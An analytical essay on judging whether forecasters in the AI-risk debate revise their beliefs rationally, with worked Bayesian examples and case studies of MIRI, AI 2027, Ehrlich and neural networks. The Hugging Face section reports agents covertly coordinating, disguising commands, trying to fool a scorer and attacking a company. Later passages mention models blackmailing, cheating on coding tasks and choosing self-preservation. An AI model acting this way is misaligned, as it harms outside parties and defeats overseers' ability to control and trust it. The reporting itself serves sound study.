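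An OpenAI employee who replied to the essay agreed that selective hiring is "very real". He said that people who worry about extinction often refuse to join, and that many who do join become stressed and leave. He doubted that keeping teams apart made much difference. He guessed that the vast majority of his colleagues did not take the risk of extinction seriously, although their leaders had warned of it in public. This is one person's impression, but if he is right, the leaders' alarm has not spread to employees as it would in Bénabou's model. Either the employees don't believe their leaders mean it, or the leaders' views have less influence than they do in the model.

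Selective hiring alone can give an organisation a lopsided view, even if nobody there is entrenched. Suppose ten equally well-informed people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 19 and 25%, an average of 10%. An AI company hires the four lowest, because the others would rather not work there, and a safety institute hires the four highest. The average is about 3% at the company and 18% at the institute. Nobody has changed their estimate to suit their employer, but each of them works every day among people with similar estimates. An outsider who hears that everyone at the institute is alarmed, or that everyone at the company is relaxed, mainly learns what kind of people each organisation hires.

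### Changing the plan and keeping the thesis

An institute can drop a research programme more easily than the belief it exists to act on, much as Pan Am could part with its hotels more easily than its airline. Keeping the belief may still be right. The institute's plans depend on both that belief and its views about what would help, and it can change those views without giving up the belief.

Suppose an institute is certain that superintelligent AI would be catastrophic unless someone first learns how to control it. The institute can afford only one project. It gives its research a 10% chance of solving the problem in time, and a campaign to halt AI development a 5% chance of succeeding, so it does the research. After some years the research is going badly, and the institute now puts its chance of success at 1%. The institute should now campaign instead. Its thesis hasn't changed and shouldn't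 have, because failing to solve a problem doesn't suggest the problem was imaginary. Its outlook is worse, since its best plan now leaves a 95% chance of catastrophe instead of 90%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), under another name, in 2000 to bring about advanced AI sooner, but within a few years he came to see such AI as a serious danger. He changed his thesis before he had a long career or a large organisation to protect. MIRI's later changes have been to its plans. In 2017 it began a new research programme, most of it unpublished, to find ways of building AI that people could understand well enough to control. At the end of 2020 its director, Nate Soares, announced that this effort had largely failed and that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication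 ahead of research, explaining that research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that the public and politicians had become more willing to listen.

MIRI stopped a failing project and told its donors before anybody forced it to, which Long Island Lighting never did. This is good evidence that MIRI can resist escalation. But it is weak evidence about whether MIRI is entrenched in its thesis, because the project's failure did not put the thesis in doubt.

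The failure of its research should not have made MIRI much more pessimistic. Suppose a small team would fail 98% of the time if controlling AI is extremely hard, and 80% of the time if it is only fairly hard. Failure is then about 1.2 times as likely in the first case, which would raise someone's probability that the problem is extremely hard from 50% to 55%. MIRI's near-certainty therefore has to rest mainly on its other arguments, and critics dispute how well its predictions have turned out. An outsider might also ask whether success would have made MIRI more hopeful. If not, the failure can't count as evidence for its pessimism.

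Anthropic's 2026 policy change is harder to interpret. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and have argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, people who worry about it should be among those building it. In 2023 the company pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

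Anthropic changed its rule for when to stop, but not its thesis that AI is dangerous or its main plan of building the most advanced models. Removing the rule lost it some goodwill but spared it a possible pause that could have done it far more harm, so the decision was not against its interests. A company that was escalating would want to remove a stopping rule as it got closer to having to obey it, but a company that had hoped its rivals would make the same promise, and then saw that they wouldn't, might also drop the rule. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so its argument depends on what it has learned about them since. Under the new condition, outsiders can watch whether Anthropic carries on when it has a clear lead and lacks adequate safeguards. If it does, its stated reason will look much weaker.

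In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a new model against its immediate commercial interest. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Evidently these results reached someone who could stop the release, and nobody had played them down enough for it to go ahead.

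OpenAI changed its plan for one model, but it didn't change its broader plan to build more capable AI or, as far as outsiders can tell, its thesis. The company has said for years that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, and that testing and gradual release can keep the danger under control. Holding back a model that does badly in a test follows from this thesis. But a company whose managers thought human extinction was a fantasy might have done the same, because a model that exceeds its instructions can bring lawsuits and lose customers, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up revenue when a test goes badly, but very little evidence of how likely its leaders think a catastrophe is.

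## How to read a record of predictions and revisions

People in both camps have spent years writing books, giving interviews and posting online, so an outsider has plenty of old predictions to check against events.

### Sorting the statements

The first step is to collect dated statements in their original words. It helps to decide which ones to collect before reading them, such as every forecast in a person's first book or one interview a year, because anyone who looks for a person's best or worst predictions will find some. The exact wording matters because vague words let a forecaster claim success whatever happens. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), a paper on prediction competitions, points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%.

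The next step is to separate the core thesis from the claims around it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists were often right to keep a theory after one of its predictions had failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he divided a research programme into a hard core, which its supporters are very reluctant to give up, and auxiliary hypotheses, which connect the core to things people can observe. For example, an astronomer using Newton's laws to predict where a planet will be also needs the positions and masses of nearby bodies. If the planet turns up in the wrong place, some part of the combination is false, but logic doesn't show which.

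In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's laws predicted it would be. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet should be. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot in 1846. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet he called Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the oddity by replacing Newton's theory of gravity. Both of Le Verrier's proposals protected Newton's theory from a failed prediction, but neither was an ad hoc defence, because astronomers could use each one to work out where to look. Responding to the failed searches by claiming that Vulcan must be invisible would have been an ad hoc defence.

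Lakatos called a programme progressive if each new version predicts something that its predecessors and rivals don't, and some of those predictions come true. In the extract *Science as Successful Prediction*, he calls these extra predictions "excess empirical content". A programme is degenerating if its supporters only explain failures after the event, or if their new predictions keep failing too.

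The table applies this to Daniel, the invented campaigner, and Victor, the invented sceptic. It lists what each claim ruled out, because a claim compatible with every outcome can't be tested.

| | Daniel | Victor |
|---|---|---|
| Core thesis | Nobody will be able to control advanced AI, and it will kill everyone | AI can't threaten humanity, because it only imitates text |
| Auxiliary claim, made in 2023 | By the end of 2025, AI agents will be running large companies without supervision | No language model will solve a new olympiad mathematics problem this decade |
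| What the claim ruled out | People still running every large company in 2026 | A model solving one before 2030 |
| What happened | People were still running them | Models solved several in 2025 |
| An ad hoc defence | "The AI is in charge, but it hides this" | "That isn't real reasoning" |
| A revision | "Agents lose track after a few days. Once they can work for a month, a large company will hand over its management within a year" | "They rely on the many worked solutions they have read, so they will fail at these twenty problems, which are unlike any of them" |

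Daniel and Victor could also admit that they were wrong and lower their credence in the core thesis. They wouldn't be making a new prediction, but Lakatos's criterion shouldn't count that against them, because they wouldn't be defending anything. The criterion applies to someone who changes an auxiliary claim to leave the core thesis untouched.

A revision only gives its author another claim to test. If models solve Victor's twenty problems, and he then produces twenty more and models solve those too, his programme is degenerating even though he made a testable claim each time. Lakatos insisted that a degenerating programme can recover, so calling it degenerating describes its current state and can't prove that its core is false.

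### Excuses, and when they are good ones

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from experts on politics. In a 2005 book, he described the few excuses they kept making when they turned out to be wrong. He called these excuses belief-system defences, though each of them is sometimes fair.

| Defence | When it is fair |
|---|---|
| "The conditions I named never came about" | The forecaster stated the conditions beforehand, and other people can check that they didn't hold |
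| "Something from outside the subject interfered" | Nobody had good reason to expect it, and the forecast would probably have come true without it |
| "I was almost right" | Independent records show how close it came |
| "Only the timing was off" | The argument never depended on the date, and the forecaster gives a new date and becomes somewhat less confident |
| "Nobody can predict this kind of thing" | The forecaster was just as unsure before the result |
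| "It was the right mistake to make" | The forecaster is defending what they did, not how probable they said the event was |
| "Unlikely things sometimes happen" | They gave the event 90%, say, and about nine in ten of their other 90% forecasts have come true |

Someone who expected Quebec to vote for independence in 1995 could fairly claim to have been almost right, because 49.4% of voters chose it. Daniel might say that a false alarm about extinction does less harm than a missed one. That may justify his campaign, but it doesn't excuse his saying 95%.

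Tetlock's experts used these defences selectively. Those whose forecasts had failed often said that the predicted outcome had almost happened or that something had interfered, but those whose forecasts had come true hardly ever said they had been lucky. It therefore helps to check whether someone who makes these excuses has ever accepted them from an opponent.

The timing defence, that a prediction was wrong only about the date, comes up constantly in arguments about AI. People tend to forget that if they thought a catastrophe could have happened by now, the years without one should make them less confident that it will ever happen. Suppose that in 2005 a forecaster gave an 80% chance that AI would eventually cause a catastrophe, and thought that if one was coming, it had an even chance of happening in each decade that began without one. The 80 points split into 40 for a catastrophe by 2015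 and 40 for a later one. Nothing had happened by 2015, so the first 40 points are ruled out. That leaves 40 for a later catastrophe and 20 for none, so the credence should be 40 out of 60, or 67%. By 2025 it should be 50%. Other evidence from those twenty years, such as progress in AI, might justify raising it again. But a forecaster who is still at 80% and offers only the timing defence has treated two decades without a catastrophe as no evidence.

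### Ehrlich's famines and the long wait for neural networks

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by saying that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. His core thesis was that there were already more people than the Earth could support and that this would end in disaster. The date, the scale of the famines and the claim that nobody could prevent them were auxiliary. Together they ruled out the possibility that harvests would keep up with population in the 1970s.

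Food production per person rose across the world, and death rates fell. Famines still killed a few million people in the 1970s, and several of those famines were in countries that were at war or had just been.

A later edition of the book gave the dates as the 1970s and 1980s. In 2009 Ehrlich and his wife Anne wrote that they had underestimated the new high-yield crops, that the book's scenarios had not been predictions, and that perhaps its most serious flaw was being too optimistic. In 2015 he told the *New York Times* that timing means something very different to an ecologist than to an ordinary person.

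The remark about scenarios fairly describes the book's three imagined futures, which Ehrlich offered as possibilities, but not its opening, which he stated as fact. The crops are also a poor excuse, because India had imported thousands of tonnes of high-yield wheat seed from Mexico in 1966, two years before the book came out. The defence about timing would have been respectable if he had become less sure, but in 2018 he told the *Guardian* that the collapse of civilisation was a near certainty within decades.

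Ehrlich's record also includes a proper test, a bet that he and two colleagues accepted in 1980 with Julian Simon, an economist who thought human ingenuity would keep resources cheap. Ehrlich's side chose five metals and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the prices, adjusted for inflation, had risen by 1990, and Ehrlich would pay it if they had fallen. All five fell, and Ehrlich sent a cheque for $576. Afterwards he said metal prices were only marginally important.

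Ehrlich had some reason to feel unlucky. Economists who later repeated the bet for every ten-year period since 1900 found that his side would have won more often than not. But he had picked the metals himself, and he called them marginal only after he had lost. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, such as rising temperatures and shrinking cropland per person. These were testable, and many did continue. Simon declined because they measured the state of the environment, whereas he had been arguing about how well people lived. On famine, Ehrlich's changes look mostly like ad hoc defences, and he grew no less confident as his predictions failed. He may still have been right that population growth does other kinds of damage.

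Neural network researchers, whose method is behind today's AI, would have looked nearly as bad for long periods. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, a simple network that learned from examples, and the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected it to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that single-layer perceptrons could not learn some very simple distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two switches is on. Most funding and interest then went elsewhere.

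In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train networks with several layers, which could learn distinctions that the perceptron could not. By the late 1990s a system built by Yann LeCun and his colleagues was reading more than a tenth of the cheques written in the United States. Then other methods caught up and were easier to use, and neural networks went out of fashion again. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on them, arguing that the networks needed more data and faster computers.

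Taken alone, this was the timing defence. But it could be tested, because the same kind of network should do better once it had enough data and computing power. In 2012 Hinton and two students trained a large network on 1.2 million photographs and entered it in an image-recognition contest. It got 15.3% wrong, and the next best entry got 26.2% wrong. Similar networks soon took over speech recognition and translation. The researchers had also dropped some secondary claims. For example, around 2006 Hinton's group thought that networks with many layers needed a special preparatory stage of training, but the 2012 network did without it.

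Unlike Ehrlich, the researchers had real successes to show during the lean years, such as the cheques, and they said what would improve the results before anyone could try it. An observer in 1975 would have seen neither, only some broken promises and a proof of the programme's limits, so leaving it was reasonable at that point.

People with unpopular theories like to point out that everybody laughed at neural networks, a story that is famous because it ended well. Douglas Lenat was as persistent as Hinton, but his project never produced the general intelligence he had hoped for. He began in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, one rule at a time, so that a computer could reason with it, and he was still working on the project when he died in 2023. Knowing who was right about neural networks is also little help in the present dispute, because the people who were right are now divided,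 with Hinton and Bengio alarmed about AI risk and LeCun dismissive of it.

### One event, two correct updates

Both camps will probably spend years citing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do.

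On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks in which an agent has to break into software through a particular weakness and retrieve hidden data. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but the stuck agents noticed traces of others in a shared store of software packages and started leaving messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined in attacking Hugging Face.

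Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they don't seem to have been after the answers. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts to see whether they had found the flag in the intended way. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. Some risked failing their own tasks to find out things that would help the others. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale.

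The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. To go through more than a thousand very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They didn't investigate earlier incidents during training. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says that, apart from the cuts it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

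Suppose two people accept all this and agree that such an event was twice as likely if advanced AI threatens a catastrophe as if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of 2 is only for illustration. By Bayes' rule, each of them doubles their odds:

| | Credence before | Odds before | Odds after | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 90% | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | about 95% |
| Dismissive | 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | about 2% |

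Both have updated correctly, but they still disagree, and the gap between them is slightly wider in percentage points than before. A journalist who interviewed them in June and again in September would probably write that neither had changed their view.

After seven separate events of the same strength, however, the dismissive person's odds would be 128 to 99, a credence of 56%. Seven such events pointing the other way would bring the alarmed person down to about 7%. If someone has granted over the years that several events counted against their view, but their credence hasn't changed, they have under-reacted unless they can name other events that offset those.

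The events have to be separate. The first news of the attack, METR's report and the essays about it all describe the same week in July. A person who started at 1% and doubled their odds for each of these three accounts would reach 7.5%, when the evidence justified 2%.

In practice the two people would argue about the ratio. They could make progress by each saying which details they would have expected. Bad containment, which LeCun blamed, explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them cooperated without instructions. Someone who had said that AI agents would never cooperate this way was wrong about an auxiliary claim. But the agents were apparently trying to pass a test, so someone who had predicted that AI would seek power for its own sake can't count this as a success. It might still support the broader worry that AI will break rules to reach whatever goal it has.

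*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things that Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had got badly wrong before she saw the evidence. She had assumed, for example, that only a few agents were involved and that they wanted to steal the answers. She compiled the list afterwards, so it depends on her memory, but few people record their mistakes at all. At the end of August, she also predicted that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be capable of keeping a hidden operation running inside an AI company. An outsider can record that prediction with a date of February 2027, but the word "capable" will make it hard to check. If nobody finds such an operation by then, she could say that agents were able to run one and didn't, or that they hid it well.

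### Measuring movement without agreeing on the evidence

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, offer a test that avoids the argument about ratios and needs only a series of someone's stated probabilities. The basic idea is that how much a person changes her mind should match, on average, how much surer she becomes of the answer.

"Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating" measures the uncertainty in a credence p as p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and zero at 0% or 100%. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in credence. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule with sound starting assumptions, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

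Suppose three people are at 50% on whether a new model has some dangerous ability. A test that gives the right answer 80% of the time comes back, and later they learn the truth. The first person gives the result its full weight. A result that is right 80% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 4, so her odds go from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1 and she moves to 80%, or to 20% if the test found nothing. Either way she has moved by 0.3, and the square of that is 0.09. Four times in five the test was right, and she moves another 0.2 when she learns the truth. One time in five it was wrong, and she moves 0.8. The expected movement in this second step is

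0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16

and her total is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Her uncertainty began at 0.25 and ended at zero, so the two match.

The second person gives the result half its weight. In log-odds, where Bayes' rule adds instead of multiplying, she adds half as much as she should. This multiplies her odds by the square root of 4, which is 2, so they rise to 2 to 1, or 67%. The third person ignores the test.

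| Weight given to the test | Movement after the test | Movement at the truth if the test was right | Movement at the truth if it was wrong | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.090 | 0.040 | 0.640 | 0.250 |
| Half | 0.028 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.206 |
| None | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The second person's expected movement is 0.206, which is too little, so over many such questions her under-reaction would show up. Oddly, the person who ignored the evidence altogether gets exactly the right total. Some algebra explains why. For any single change, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals

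(2 × old credence − 1) × (old credence − new credence)

Someone who updates properly can't know in advance which way she will move next, so for her this averages zero. But it is also zero for any change that starts from 50%, even an unreasonable one, because the first bracket is then zero. The test detects whether people's credences tend to move back towards 50% or away from it. The half-weight updater also passes at her first step, and fails only when the truth comes out.

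Someone who has been at 90% for twenty years passes this test, because her movement is zero and her uncertainty hasn't fallen. She will keep passing until something settles the question. Suppose she holds many claims at 90% until they are settled. If 90% of them prove true, her average movement is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, which equals the fall in uncertainty, so she still passes. If only 60% prove true, her average movement is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33, far more than the 0.09 fall in uncertainty, and she fails. Most of the AI debate's central question can't be checked this way, and nobody could do the check after an extinction.

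A single recorded belief can't fail the test for moving too little, even if it moves steadily to certainty. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. If he starts with a 50% chance and fifty days pass without a gaffe, an observer's credence should rise by about a percentage point a day until it reaches 100%. The squares of these steps add up to only about 0.005, though uncertainty has fallen by 0.25. The observer has still updated correctly, because in campaigns where the politician does make a gaffe, the credence drops all at once. Similarly, someone who fears an AI catastrophe by a certain date may be right to lower their credence only slightly each month that passes without one.

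Moving too much is easier to prove. A Bayesian who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69. A commentator who swung between 20% and 80% eight times would exceed that. For groups of forecasts, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the main version of their test only where total movement is at least 3. That takes about 12 questions for well-calibrated forecasts that start at 50% and get settled, and more than 30 for ones that start at 90%. Few people who argue about AI risk have published that many numerical forecasts, so the outsider usually has to rely on reading and classifying.

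### How far other people move

Someone whose predictions move too little is hard to judge without a comparison. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 world events, and found that their predictions moved about 20% too much. On the face of it, then, ordinary forecasters change their minds too quickly. Those who moved a lot on one question also tended to on others, which suggests a lasting habit.

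Whether people revise their views too much or too little seems to depend on how strong the evidence is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in an experiment, and in betting and financial markets, that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. Most daily news about world events is weak evidence. If the same holds for AI, people in both camps will probably overreact to each week's announcements and respond too little to the rare result that ought to change their minds.

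McDiarmid and colleagues (2021) studied scientists facing strong evidence about their own subject. They asked research psychologists how much they believed in certain published effects, before and after four large projects tried to replicate them. The psychologists estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021), a thesis on the research, reports 1,096 participants.

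The psychologists revised their beliefs in the right direction, and by about as much as they had predicted. But they revised them less than a Bayesian model implied they should if they trusted the results, whether the new evidence supported the effect or counted against it. The researchers found no sign that participants became more critical of a replication when it threatened their existing beliefs, or that those personally invested in an effect changed their beliefs less. People who scored higher on intellectual humility changed theirs slightly more.

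The condition about trust matters because someone who suspects that a replication was badly done should revise their view less than the model implies, so part of the shortfall may have been reasonable. The stakes were also smaller than in a career built on a single thesis, and these people knew that researchers were studying how they changed their minds.

Still, the result makes it harder to attribute every case of under-reaction to a personal stake. Suppose an expert who is 80% confident in a claim sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/16. Her odds should fall from 4:1 to 1:4, and her confidence to 20%. If informed people with nothing invested typically drop only to 50%, and she does the same, she has under-reacted, but probably not because of anything she stands to lose. If she stops at 75%, the ordinary tendency to under-react no longer explains it, and an outsider has good reason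 to return to the list of what she would lose by changing her mind.

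## Applying the checks to those alarmed about AI

Few people would lose more by changing their answer on AI risk than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so changing their minds publicly would be about as hard for them as for Daniel, the invented campaigner. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse them of holding a theory that explains events only after they happen. The three say that the pair foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable AI behave in a friendly way, and that when the evidence came in, the pair said their theory had always been compatible with it.

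The accusers have a stake too. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to have AI take over all human jobs, and they could hardly keep running it if they came to believe the book. Barnett made a similar charge in an online essay in 2023, before the company existed, so the company didn't create his opinion, though it may now help sustain it. Their motive matters less than usual here because anyone can compare the charge with what Yudkowsky and his colleagues wrote years ago.

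### What MIRI wrote before language models

The first half of the charge is fair, and Yudkowsky has more or less admitted it. He said in a 2023 interview that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had expected this kind of technology to become. That surprise gave him a reason to expect dangerous AI sooner. The friendliness of the same models was also a surprise, but a reassuring one, and a fair assessment has to count both.

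The second half is only partly right. In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky discussed a proposal to teach AI to value human happiness by training it to recognise smiling faces. He warned that such a system might seem to work in training but fail in new conditions, for example by filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles once it had the power to. In a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, Rob Bensinger, who later worked for MIRI, argued that a superintelligence would understand what people wanted, but that this would not make it want the same. Yudkowsky and others from MIRI gave Barnett much the same answer in 2023. This defence long predates ChatGPT, so it isn't ad hoc.

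A theory can allow for an outcome without predicting it. Nobody reading the 2008 chapter could have told whether a system like GPT-5 would be easy or hard to keep polite. Suppose Yudkowsky would have said in 2015 that such a system had a 60% chance of being easy to keep polite if his thesis was right, and a 90% chance if it was wrong. The likelihood ratio is two thirds, so someone 95% confident in the thesis should have dropped to about 93%. An outsider wouldn't notice so small a change, and since he never wrote such figures down, nobody can say whether he should have made it.

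### Which observations count

Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence" about what AI systems want, because companies repeatedly train them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be equally suspicious of anybody. In their example, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without some specific sign. The comparison is incomplete because people have long experience of coworkers who bring cookies, and nobody trained this one to appear generous. Still, it is reasonable to ask what a friendly model would have to do before its friendliness counted as evidence of what it wants.

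In an online appendix to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six observations that they think do count as evidence for their view. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update. Chatbots also drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide. They say this is just what one would expect if training gives AI alien drives that only mostly coincide with being helpful.

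Barnett and colleagues object that all of this is human behaviour, and point out that Hitler was a person. That objection is too easy to make, because people have done almost everything at some time. Nearly any misbehaviour would therefore fit a theory of "human drives", so that theory is no more testable than the theory of alien drives. One reader of their essay added that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous enough.

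They have a better point when they say that such behaviour is rare. Suppose that 60% of new models would misbehave in a certain test if the alien-drives theory is true, and 30% if it is false. Each model that misbehaves then doubles the odds in the theory's favour. But 40% of models would behave well if the theory is true and 70% if it is false, so each model that behaves well cuts the odds by more than two fifths. A list of six failures leaves out the passes, which also have to be counted.

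Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that we can learn little from today's AI about the AI that matters. They describe a gap between "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it could. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, and the ideas then have to work on the first try. If so, friendly chatbots are weak evidence of safety, but the six observations should also be weak evidence of danger, unless failing is more informative than succeeding. It may be, since a student who fails arithmetic will probably fail calculus, while one who passes may still fail it. That defence works only if today's models are failing the easy version of the problem. Barnett and colleagues think the models are mostly passing it, since language models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 became much better at doing what users asked.

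Barnett and colleagues also doubt that the gap is sharp. They say Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can notice and correct problems. The attack on Hugging Face looks like an example of that stage, because the agents got out and OpenAI then moved to contain them, but it doesn't show that the corrections will keep up.

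Barnett and colleagues also dispute the analogy Yudkowsky and Soares draw between evolution and training. In that analogy, evolution selected people for having children, but they ended up with other desires, such as a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can only adjust the genome, which holds little of what a brain later learns, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a closer comparison, and children mostly absorb the values of those around them. If Barnett and colleagues are right, the book's thesis is much less probable, whether or not anyone is entrenched.

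The evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares are entrenched is therefore mixed. They didn't invent the distinction between understanding and caring in order to explain away a failed prediction, and they have publicly given up a failed research programme. But the uneven counting is a real sign of entrenchment. Nobody can test whether they have moved too little on the central question, because they didn't say beforehand how weaker systems would behave if they were wrong. This difficulty is partly due to the subject. A forum reader defending them argued that certain dangers may not appear until AI is very capable, and a logical argument for such a danger isn't silly just because nobody has observed it yet. Barnett and colleagues accept that they can't demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof, and ask only for a theory that makes testable predictions about the systems that come first.

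### The changing dates of *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* forecasters have a much better record to examine, because they publish dates and revise them. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, wrote a forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, it later read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, co-wrote *AI 2027*, so an outsider would do well to reread the 2021 forecast rather than rely on the blog's praise.

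In the new scenario, published in April 2025, AI systems take over programming at the leading company in early 2027, and events speed up from there. The authors moved their estimates later during 2025. When asked in an online discussion whether they had honestly thought the time was so short, one of them said he had. He added that he now gave it a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and that his estimate had lengthened by about a year. He called this a pleasant change after 2020 to 2024, when it had not been lengthening.

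Journalists reported the change as a retreat. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead replied in *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* (January 2026) that they had never been confident that human-level AI would arrive in 2027. The record supports them, although forecasters whose date is slipping have an obvious motive to say this. Kokotajlo and Lifland had called themselves "highly uncertain" when they launched the AI 2027 scenario. But they had also put the year in its title, so it is understandable that readers who remembered only the title thought they were confident.

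The forecasts had been getting later, but AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier. It forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both cited METR's revised measurements of how long a task AI can complete, which showed a faster trend, and newly tested models that had stayed on that trend. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete with 80% reliability, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one, because Claude Opus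 4.6 had impressed him.

These reasons are not equally good, though Kokotajlo did distinguish between them. In a simple model where task length doubles at a steady rate, ten doublings take 55 months at 5.5 months each and 40 months at 4 months each, so the measurements alone would bring the date forward by 15 months. Lowering the required task length from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. The project's own model is more complicated, but this estimate suggests that most of his change probably followed from data that anyone can look up, and a smaller part from his impression of one AI model.

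The AI Futures Project also counted the opinions of researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner. If nobody at these companies thought an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so it was reasonable to treat the fact that some do as slight evidence for it. But those researchers have a stake in their own products. The project said it gave their opinions little weight and noted that many other researchers expect a longer wait.

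The project also graded its old scenario and found that events were moving at roughly 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*. The scenario reaches this stage of automation in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, it would take about 35 months, until March 2028. The project described this as "close to being on track", which is generous when events are moving about a third slower than the scenario, particularly since the project was grading its own work. But it published the figure, so critics can recalculate it.

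In August 2026 the same team reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its forecast dates had become slightly earlier again. It also felt somewhat more confident because it had added new forecasting methods to the one based on METR's measurements. This is a sensible reason for confidence if the methods could have given conflicting dates.

On dates, these authors show few signs of entrenchment. In 2025 they moved their estimates later, which embarrassed them, and in 2026 they moved them earlier, which helped them. The first revision is more convincing because they had a reason to avoid it. One of them mentions four years of estimates that never lengthened. That is less flattering, because a long run of revisions in one direction may mean that each was too small, though it may also mean that AI kept surprising everybody. None of these revisions shows how likely the authors think a catastrophe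 is once such AI exists.

### Was GPT-5 evidence about danger?

When GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, White House adviser David Sacks concluded that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and fellow adviser Sriram Krishnan said the notion of imminent human-level AI was now "effectively proven wrong". The 20 safety advocates in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, published that December, mostly pushed their forecasts back a little and remained committed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that human-level AI even within 30 years would be a huge deal that many people should be working on.

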